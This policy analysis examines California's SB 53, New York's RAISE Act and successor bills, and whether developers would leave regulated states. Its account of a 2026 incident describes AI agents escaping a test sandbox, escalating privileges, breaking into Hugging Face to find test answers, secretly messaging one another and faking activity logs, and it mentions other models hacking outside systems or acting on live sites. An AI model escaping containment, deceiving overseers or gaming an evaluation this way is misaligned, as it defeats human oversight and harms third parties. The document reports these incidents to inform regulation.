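Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it at the developers, who can't do it alone. A hospital or a water utility can take precautions that no developer can take for it. But it can't stop someone from stealing a model's weights or notice that a model is deceiving its developer, so her argument supports adding rules for those industries while keeping the rules for developers.

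The passage of time may weaken the argument more than any of these critics do. Newsom asked for disclosure first because the evidence was thin. By November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues judged that risks once considered hypothetical had become "serious, documented concerns", and they wrote that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". A legislature that copies California's text in 2027 will have more evidence than California had, so it will need a new reason to require only disclosure.

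## What has the first year of California's law shown?

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, but there is still little public evidence about how well it works. The most useful evidence comes from an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked another company. California's emergency office concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

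### What the law has produced so far

No official count of the frameworks that developers have posted under SB 53 is public. Compiling one would be hard because each developer posts its framework on its own website and, unlike in New York and Illinois, does not have to register with the state. The state also has not rated how specific the frameworks are. It would have few standards to use, because SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to a California Assembly analysis. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed the right level of detail as one of the choices California faces in implementing the law.

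The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates nine AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development as they neared certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 permits this if the company publishes the change and its reasons. The finding doesn't show that the law caused these changes, though the law does give companies a reason to promise less by fining them for breaking their own promises.

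California has at least set up a way to receive reports. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially. Large developers also use the portal to submit summaries of risks from internal use of their models. The office has not published a count of either kind of report. A large developer on the default three-month schedule should have sent about three summaries by now.

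The first official information on incidents should come in the annual report that the office must produce from 1 January 2027, but readers may not learn much from it. Under the statutory text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the report covers only incidents that the office has reviewed. The office must review what developers send but only "may" review what the public sends, and the text does not require it to say how many internal-use summaries it received. If the report lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether nothing happened, nothing met the definition, or a company did not report an incident.

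Legislators have the same difficulty. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 covered by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She was complaining about missing information and did not accuse a particular company of breaking the law. California has announced no penalty under SB 53. The closest it has come to enforcement is state Attorney General Rob Bonta's investigation of the OpenAI hack.

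### How OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only connection to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages from public repositories.

According to KQED's summary of OpenAI's account, the models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service. They then gave themselves higher privileges and moved from machine to machine inside the company's research network until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, might be storing the answers to the test, and they broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated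 actions within hours. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack anybody else.

Two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated with OpenAI's permission. They found that agents (copies of the models working without step-by-step supervision) had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

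Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing days after Hugging Face had stopped it, then disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had taken part. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

### Why the breach fell outside the reporting duty

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The table compares the hack with the four kinds of critical safety incident.

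| Kind of incident | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies out a model's weights, and death or injury results | The models attacked another company's systems | Any known theft of OpenAI's weights, and any injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm | Models outside their developer's control carried out a cyberattack | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
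| The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results | OpenAI lost control of its models | Any injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents faked logs and exchanged secret messages | Disputable |

The first three are straightforward. The hack involved the kind of conduct that the definition of catastrophic risk describes, but nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

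The fourth kind is harder to judge, and some accounts of the law, such as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), list only the three that require harm. SB 53 excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it. That seems narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and faking activity logs was not part of the assignment. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, and that hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack on an outside company showed materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could answer that a model told to hack with its safety filters off will predictably try to evade monitoring, and that a break-in to find test answers falls far short of mass casualties.

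No court has ruled on this. Snow's reading may be right, but others are plausible. In December, Bauer-Kahan's office said it was unclear whether the attack or any other incident of the past year had met the threshold.

A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the narrow duty, telling Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That limit is reasonable when, for example, criminals hack a developer's payroll system, which teaches the developer nothing about the dangers of its models. The defense is weaker here because the models themselves were the attackers.

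Hugging Face was not the only case. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models within days, and Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, concluded that no breakout so far had clearly met the definition in California's law, or the essentially identical ones in New York and Illinois. If the same attack happened in March 2027, it would therefore be unclear in three states, instead of one, whether it met the legal definition.

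Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That is hard to check, and Wiener has an obvious interest in the answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, made the more modest claim that the bill would have let the state start work on mandatory audits. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

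### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be made stricter. It had withheld its support from the bill until after Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major AI developer to request changes to the law.

OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes a post in which OpenAI defined these as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

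The monitoring proposal addresses a real weakness, because a reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI was slow to discover this one. If it had connected the attack to its tests at noon on Monday, 20 July, and the incident had qualified under SB 53, the report would have been due by 4 August. Under a 24-hour deadline, it would have been due at noon on Tuesday. Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by then, so neither deadline would have helped it. Earlier monitoring might have helped, particularly if somebody had followed up the irregular activity in May.

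But OpenAI's definition is narrow. It fits the Hugging Face attack almost exactly, but would probably miss a model that escaped its sandbox without breaking into anything else. OpenAI had disclosed such a case the day before it disclosed the attack. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The passages Engadget quoted also call for monitoring, but not for an outside body to check it or for the company to report what it finds.

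Others doubted the motive. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of the software company AI Squared, said the added costs could create a "moat" around established developers, though he accepted that the protections might still be necessary. The effect on competition would depend on which companies had to do the monitoring. If California confined the duty to large frontier developers, as it has most of SB 53's duties, a start-up with little revenue would not bear the cost.

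The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and the definition of a critical safety incident did not change. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks 18 days before OpenAI did.

### How reliable are companies' own accounts?

Because no breakout clearly triggered a report, the public has depended on companies volunteering information or on others finding it. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The Gemini case bore out a warning KQED had given in July, that silence from Google and other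 developers did not mean that nothing had happened at those companies.

Some companies have been more forthcoming. Anthropic reported to the US government that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but looked for the real one when the practice form failed to load. The applications were filed in May and August, but Anthropic did not disclose them publicly until October.

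Even a voluntary investigation by outsiders can leave out the most important questions. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had seen irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Mission Local quotes Calvin's complaint that the report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

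Those omissions matter particularly under SB 53 because a large developer must follow its published framework whether or not an incident is reportable, and the framework must cover internal use and internal governance. If OpenAI committed in its framework to a certain response to warning signs and did not respond that way, the Attorney General could have a case. To find out, he would need to know who saw what in May and what they did about it, but OpenAI kept that out of the inquiry.

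Companies' formal risk reports may have similar gaps. Moses argues that the reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information, such as cases of models going rogue, though he doesn't offer a systematic comparison. Outsiders would struggle to make one because SB 53 doesn't require developers to let anyone check their reports against their internal data.

Employees are another possible source of correction. Winshell argues that late amendments to SB 53 weakened whistleblower protections and reduced the number of people who qualify for them. Moses considers the protections relatively good and a low priority for reform. Experience can't yet settle the disagreement, because employees' reports are exempt from public-records law and the state has not said whether it has received any.

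The Hugging Face case suggests that Winshell's argument is the stronger one. A network engineer at OpenAI might have noticed the strange traffic in May and wanted to tell the Attorney General. If the engineer's job did not include managing the risk of critical safety incidents, SB 53's protection for covered employees would not apply. A safety researcher would qualify, but would need grounds to believe either that the company had broken the law or that there was a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If the state is right that the hack was not reportable, keeping quiet about it did not violate the reporting duty, so the researcher would probably have to rely on the second ground. The narrow definition of an incident therefore also limits what whistleblowers can report with protection.

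### California's response

Newsom signed two laws on auditing in September 2026. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for independent verification organizations, outside bodies that the state certifies to assess AI models for safety. Developers can choose whether to use them. As an incentive, if someone later sues a company over harm from its AI, a court can treat the assessment as relevant to liability, though not as conclusive. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, requires AI auditors to join a state registry from 2029 and meet standards of independence and integrity. It is unclear whether there will be enough competent auditors.

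On 18 September, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It set deadlines for the agency that will carry out both laws: 1 May 2027 for publishing the criteria that verification organizations have to meet, and 1 December 2027 for the preparatory work on the auditor registry. It also asked for recommendations on four possible changes to the law:

- placing verification organizations inside large developers' offices to carry out periodic audits;
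- requiring independent verification of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the recent losses of control.

The recommendations, published on 18 November, went beyond those questions. According to the Governor of California's press release, they propose that the state rather than the companies should set baseline safety standards, and that independent testing should cover training, development and deployment. They would also expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)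 reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

This is a large change from "trust but verify", because the state would decide what counts as safe enough. However, the recommendations are advice to the governor and don't change anyone's legal duties.

Legislators turned much of that advice into bills on 7 December, the first day of the new session. The main one, AB 1, would rewrite SB 53 and rename it the ASSURE Act. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) explains that it would make loss-of-control incidents like the summer's reportable within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. State-assigned evaluators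 would work inside the large developers, and the emergency office could issue orders, including to suspend a model's training, use or release.

AB 1 would also cover more companies. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the two bills, reports that it would lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present figure. A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whatever its revenue. That would include well-funded start-ups with few customers. The bill would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, so a company could face legal trouble for publishing a report that played down the automation of AI research.

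SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, targets the pace of development. It would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing resources between risk mitigation, research and serving customers, and an independent body would verify the figures. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the emergency office could limit the computing used for frontier research, delay the internal use of models that automate that research, and set a minimum share of computing for risk mitigation. Mowshowitz endorses both bills but expects some very good objections to SB 27's main provisions.

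| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it adds to SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Law; certification criteria due by 1 May 2027 | State-certified verifiers, which developers may choose to use |
| AB 1405 | Law; registry from 2029 | Registration and independence standards for AI auditors |
| Order N-9-26 | In force | Deadlines for both audit laws, and a request for recommendations |
| November recommendations | Advice only | Would add state safety standards, mandatory testing, shutdown power and a possible cap on recursive self-improvement |
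| AB 1 | Proposal | Would add wider and faster incident reporting, evaluators inside large developers, emergency orders and stronger whistleblower protection |
| SB 27 | Proposal | Would add monthly computing reports and state power to limit computing for frontier research |

The December bills may change a great deal or fail. Bonta is sponsoring both, but legislators won't start work in earnest until 4 January 2027, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. A California law ordinarily takes effect the January after its passage, so AB 1, if passed, would not apply before January 2028 unless its supporters find a faster route. One such route, an urgency clause, needs a two-thirds vote.

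### What a state copying the law should do differently

The definition of a critical safety incident is the part of SB 53 that most clearly needs rewriting. A state that copies the law should require developers to report a serious loss of control even if nobody is hurt, and should specify that incidents during training, evaluation and internal use count. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, recommends both changes. It also recommends independent investigation of the most serious cases and rules on what data a developer must preserve. The faked activity logs show why preservation matters, since an investigator who arrives months later needs records that the model could not have altered.

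The worry that officials would miss serious reports among trivial ones now looks exaggerated. The governor's office counts "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere, few enough for an emergency office to review. A state could still exclude minor cases, for instance by requiring a report only when a model gets past a security control or acts on an outside system without permission.

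A second change, at almost no cost, would be for the state to publish quarterly counts of the incident reports and internal-use summaries it has received, and to keep a public list of the companies the law covers. With those counts, California's legislators would have known in August whether developers were at least filing their paperwork. The registration rules in New York and Illinois already provide such a list of companies.

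The agency that receives the reports also needs the power to demand more information. OpenAI notified the European Union's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but the office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. California's emergency office can receive a report and pass it on, but SB 53's reporting section does not give it the power to demand more information. A state that copies the law could give its agency that power, along with authority to update the reporting rules without a new statute, as New York has done.

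It is too early to say whether publishing frameworks has made developers more careful. No public measure compares their behavior before and after January 2026, and the breakouts show only that the law did not prevent some serious failures. A legislature that wants to act in early 2027 can reasonably start from SB 53's text, but it should also read AB 1, because California's Attorney General is now sponsoring that bill as SB 53's replacement.

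## Would developers leave or stop investing?

Legislatures considering a frontier AI bill will hear that developers might leave the state or invest less in it. This is unlikely for disclosure laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. A company that moves its headquarters but keeps its customers in the state still has nearly all the same duties, and complying would cost it far less than losing those customers. The warning is more credible when a law restricts what a company may build, or when the state is small.

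People who give this warning often combine four different threats:

- A company moves its headquarters, or the place where it is legally incorporated.
- It stops offering its models to people in the state.
- It keeps its existing offices but puts new offices, staff or data centers elsewhere.
- Investors put less money into the state's start-ups.

A headquarters move may relocate few jobs, even though it gets the most attention. Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin in 2021, but in 2023 it made Palo Alto its global engineering headquarters. A state could lose more when companies quietly open offices elsewhere.

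### The warnings about SB 1047

The best-known warning came in a letter from OpenAI (2024) to Scott Wiener about SB 1047, which Newsom later vetoed. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". He didn't say that OpenAI itself would leave, but he quoted Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from the Bay Area, who saw a risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Kwon didn't estimate how many people or companies would go. Incorporating elsewhere would have changed little, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already Delaware corporations based in San Francisco.

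Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in an open letter asking Newsom to veto the bill, predicted a chilling effect on "AI investment and expansion" and on small businesses. The first three signatories were computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, but most of the 228 signatures came from founders, investors and engineers. Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley and Surya Ganguli of Stanford added messages saying they feared developers would stop releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and modify and which academic researchers depend on.

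The threats to move came from start-ups. Jeffrey Quesnelle, founder of Nous Research, wrote that his company had begun moving its corporate offices out of California because of SB 1047. Shivani Mitra, the company's chief executive, called the bill an attempt at regulatory capture by "powerful monopolies", although OpenAI was lobbying against it. The bill was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train, so few of these start-ups would have had duties under it. They were mainly worried about losing access to other companies' models. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports that in June 2024 more than 100 start-ups signed a letter from the investor Y Combinator arguing that responsibility for misuse should rest with the people who misuse a model.

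Wiener replied that leaving would make no sense because the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, as PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), who had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it on safety, made the same point in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They called fears of a mass exodus "contrived" and recalled that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act and then stayed.

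This is a good reply to the threat to move headquarters, but not to the other three threats. A company can obey California's law and still prefer to hire in Texas. If it withholds its models from California, as Lofgren suggested it might, it may no longer be doing business there. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, nobody found out who was right.

### Later warnings about New York and about start-ups

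New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that IBM and Meta launched, campaigned against it. According to the group's *Don’t let the RAISE Act drive New York’s innovators, researchers, and businesses*, companies might have to move research out of the state or stop working with New York universities. In a separate statement, the group predicted that providers of open-source models would bar New York companies from using them.

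The Alliance pointed out that New York City has more than 40,000 AI or AI-adjacent jobs, and that AI has attracted over $21 billion in venture capital to the state since 2018. These figures measure the industry's size, but not how much the bill would harm it. By the Alliance's count, 71 percent of the AI start-ups build applications, and such companies often use models that others have trained.

Other critics warned that developers might not offer their models in New York. The Decoder reported in *New York may soon require AI giants to publish safety protocols* that Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, considered this unlikely because New York has the third-largest state economy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more concerned about the effect on smaller companies. The Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, answered that the bill targeted only the largest companies.

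These predictions all concerned a stricter bill than the one that became law. The original bill's maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Andrews noted, while the final act sets them at $1 million and $3 million. The original also covered some "distilled" models, which are smaller models that a developer trains to imitate a larger one. The final version leaves these out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

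By August 2025, when SB 53 was before California's legislature, OpenAI was warning that start-ups, rather than its own engineers, might leave the state. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's Code of Practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He also warned against a liability regime that would push start-ups out of California, and compared the danger to the effect of the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which made it much harder to build housing in the state.

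In a summary of the letter, OpenAI (2025) explained its concern about start-ups: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." This is a reasonable argument for exempting small companies, as SB 53 does for most of its duties. OpenAI also concedes here that compliance costs would not drive it away.

Newsom did not get a bill that accepted the European code, but in Illinois, state Senator Bill Cunningham introduced one that would accept it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which is separate from SB 315, would also protect developers that publish safety plans from liability for catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly.

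### Why OpenAI now supports state laws

The table shows how the main positions changed.

| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic | Trade groups | Main warning from opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Opposed | Asked for changes, then judged it probably beneficial | Chamber of Progress opposed | Engineers and companies would leave; investment would fall |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Withheld support until Newsom had signed | Supported | Chamber of Progress and Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed; TechNet and others opposed unless amended | Burdens on start-ups; differing rules |
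| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Supported at signing | Supported at signing | AI Alliance opposed the June 2025 version | Research would move; companies would withhold models |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Supported | Supported | TechNet, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed | No auditors or standards yet |

The trade groups' positions on SB 53 come from a California Assembly analysis, which cautions that some groups may not have had time to respond to late amendments. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), opponents in Illinois mainly objected that the state was requiring audits before certified auditors, audit methods or agreed safety standards existed. That objection is about whether companies can comply, and it gives them no particular reason to leave Illinois.

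In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called OpenAI's new position "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar safeguards, these become a national baseline in practice, and Congress eventually writes the baseline into federal law. He wrote that OpenAI had supported all three state laws, as well as independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. He also endorsed four more California bills, on safety verification, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots, and gene synthesis. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and he attributed the change to a recent jump in what AI models can do.

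That may well be true, but OpenAI had other reasons to change its position, including that the bills had become milder. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A company that already publishes a safety framework gives up little by supporting a duty to publish one. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because in 2024 OpenAI argued that frontier safety was a job for the federal government and barely discussed the bill's provisions. By 2026, it was encouraging states to act until Congress did.

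Reverse federalism would also suit OpenAI commercially. If many states copied a text that it accepted, it would have fewer different rules to follow and less reason to fear a strict one. It might also gain an advantage over smaller rivals, because lawyers and safety reports would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue a smaller share of that revenue than they would cost one with $500 million. But Lehane asked legislators to exempt small rivals, which a company would not do if it mainly wanted to burden them. The rivals most likely to suffer are those just above the revenue threshold.

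Not everyone who ran OpenAI shared its support for these laws. While OpenAI was supporting the act that Bores had sponsored, its president, Greg Brockman, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund that was trying to defeat him in an election, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*.

### What a company would save by moving

A state's law applies to a company because of some link between them, which lawyers call a nexus. None of the three states uses the location of a company's headquarters as the nexus.

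California's SB 53 has no geographic clause (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025), so it reaches even further than Wiener's reply to OpenAI suggested. It would cover a developer in Texas with no customers in California, though a California court might have no power over such a company. A company that sells to Californians would find it much harder to argue that the court has no power over it.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A developer that moves its laboratory from Manhattan to New Jersey still deploys its model in New York as long as New Yorkers can use it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the law slightly too narrowly, as covering developers who make their models available in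 New York. A developer with no customers in the state would also be covered if it trained its model there, and probably if its own staff used the model in a New York office.

Leaving New York's market could also require a developer to restrict its customers in other states. Suppose a software company in Ohio builds a tool on the developer's model and sells it to a hospital in Buffalo. The model is now arguably operating in New York, even though the developer has no customer there. To be sure of escaping the law, the developer would have to forbid the Ohio company from serving New Yorkers and check that it complied.

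The Illinois General Assembly attached similar wording only to registration and fees, so the other duties have no geographic limit.

| What the developer does | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves its headquarters but keeps selling in the state | Still covered | Still covered | Still covered |
| Trains its models elsewhere but keeps selling in the state | Still covered | Still covered | Still covered |
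| Stops selling in the state but keeps an office that uses the model | Still covered | Probably still covered | Still covered |
| Stops selling in the state and closes every office there | Covered by the wording, but perhaps beyond the state's power to enforce | Not covered, if nobody else brings the model into the state | No registration; other duties as in California |

An AI developer that moves to Texas but still sells its chatbot in California has the same duties in California as before. Rob Leclerc, a venture investor who signed the 2024 veto letter, compared AI developers to the early film industry, which in his account left New York for California to escape a monopoly. But moving helped those filmmakers because they could work far from the monopoly's enforcers and still show their films in New York.

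Moving staff out of California could weaken protection for whistleblowers. The employee protections in SB 53 are part of California's Labor Code, which mainly protects people who work in California. If a developer moved its safety team to Texas, those employees might lose that protection, though the company would still have to send California the same reports.

### What leaving a market would cost

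A company would therefore have to give up its sales in the state to escape most of these duties. A large frontier developer must have annual revenue of more than $500 million. If a developer just above that threshold made a tenth of its sales in New York, it would lose about $50 million in revenue a year by leaving. It would also save the cost of serving those customers, which is mostly computing. If that cost is half of revenue, the developer would lose about $25 million a year in gross profit.

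The cost of staying is harder to estimate. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, had several AI models read the RAISE bill and estimate the hours a developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart opposed the bill, and he used the stricter June 2025 text, so his upper figures might be too high for the final act. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* calls conventional estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable" and tried AI models as an alternative. But the AI estimates for the RAISE bill varied widely, so they are rough too.

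The table uses Rinehart's highest figure for an ordinary year and ten times that figure for a very bad one. It also assumes that staff time costs $200 an hour and that the developer pays $1 million a year toward New York's cost of running the law.

| | Ordinary year | Very bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 2,810 hours, $0.56 million | 28,100 hours, $5.62 million |
| Share of the state's costs | $1 million | $1 million |
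| Penalties | None | $7 million, for a first violation and two more, all at the maximum |
| **Total cost of staying** | **$1.56 million** | **$13.62 million** |
| **Gross profit lost by leaving** | **$25 million** | **$25 million** |

The developer should stay in both cases. Leaving would be cheaper only if it committed at least nine violations in an otherwise ordinary year and paid the maximum penalty for each. An audit like the one in Illinois would not change this, even if the auditor charged $5 million.

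The result depends most on the developer's gross margin on its New York sales. In the very bad year, leaving would be cheaper than staying if that margin were below about 27 percent, which is possible for a company that spends most of its revenue on computing. In an ordinary year, the margin would have to be below about 3 percent.

The table also overstates what the developer would save. The developer would still have to publish a framework and reports for California, so leaving New York would spare it little more than that state's registration, fee, shorter incident deadline and risk of penalties. Brookings also considers companies unlikely to maintain different safety practices in different states. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the laws a de facto national standard because it assumes that developers will operate in all three states and nationwide.

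A developer this close to the revenue threshold has one unusual incentive to leave. Without its New York sales, its revenue would fall to about $450 million, and the next year it would no longer count as large in any of the three states, so it could stop most of its compliance work everywhere. But it would be giving up $25 million a year to save probably a few million, and if it were growing, it would soon cross the threshold again.

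### What companies have done so far

More than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View and Meta in Menlo Park. Investors have kept funding them. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, six weeks after the law took effect.

This is weak evidence that the law did no harm. Anthropic's investors were buying a share of a worldwide business, and they might have paid as much if half of its staff had worked in Texas. We also can't tell from such deals whether a start-up failed to raise its first million. Statewide totals for hiring and venture funding are inconclusive too, because the AI boom was pushing both up and a few enormous deals dominate the funding total. A proposed state tax on billionaires gave rich founders a separate reason to leave in the same period.

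A better test would check whether companies with offices in several states shifted the same kinds of jobs away from California after September 2025. Even this test would detect only a large effect, because most of SB 53's duties apply to so few companies.

Europe has a longer record. In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" there if it couldn't. Two days later, he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI announced a Dublin office that September and said in August 2025 that it would sign the Code of Practice.

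Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, argued that when OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others signed the code, they showed it was "always a lie" to call such safeguards bad for business or impossible to follow. Their signing is good evidence that the companies could comply, but not that complying was costless, because a company might accept considerable costs to keep selling to 450 million people. The EU had also changed the AI Act substantially after Altman's threat, so nobody knows what OpenAI would have done under the earlier draft. Meta also stayed in Europe, although it refused to sign the code.

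Companies have, however, withheld products from Europe. Google released its chatbot Bard in the US and Britain in March 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. Meta launched its social network Threads in the EU five months later than elsewhere. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, blaming the bloc's competition rules, and they reached iPhones there in the spring of 2025. In September 2024, Meta released versions of its Llama 3.2 model that could interpret images, under a license that excluded people and companies based in the EU. The AI Alliance, which Meta had helped to launch, later predicted something similar for New York.

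These cases make product withdrawal the most credible of the four threats. But the companies were mostly worried about rules on personal data and competition, which limit how a product can work. A company can satisfy most of SB 53 just by publishing a document, so it has much less reason to hold a product back.

Economists have studied how regulation affects where companies locate, though mostly for factories. A 1995 review by Adam Jaffe and colleagues found little evidence that environmental rules had seriously damaged the competitiveness of American manufacturing. Michael Greenstone (2002) found a larger effect when he compared US counties. Over 15 years, counties with strict air-pollution rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to counties with lenient ones. A manufacturer could avoid the strict rules by building in another county and still sell to the same customers,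 but an AI developer can't avoid SB 53 this way.

Businesses rarely move to another state. David Neumark, Junfu Zhang and Brandon Wall studied California in the 1990s and early 2000s and found that it had a net loss of only about 0.1 percent of its jobs a year to such moves. Far more jobs came and went as businesses opened, closed, grew or shrank.

Research gives some support to OpenAI's 2024 claim that talented people might leave. Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson (2017) found that scientists with the most patents tended to move to states with lower taxes. But an income tax takes money directly from a scientist, while SB 53 places duties on the company and gives some employees extra protection.

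There is also evidence that regulation can reduce funding for start-ups. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture investment in EU technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. That law applied to very small companies, whereas most of SB 53's duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Investors might still worry that the threshold will fall, and California's AB 1 would extend the main duties to some start-ups below it.

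Threats to leave can also work without being carried out. If such warnings helped to defeat SB 1047 or weaken the first RAISE bill, developers had no need to leave. The laws that passed were the ones the largest companies could tolerate, so the lack of departures since then is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a stricter law.

### Where the warning deserves more weight

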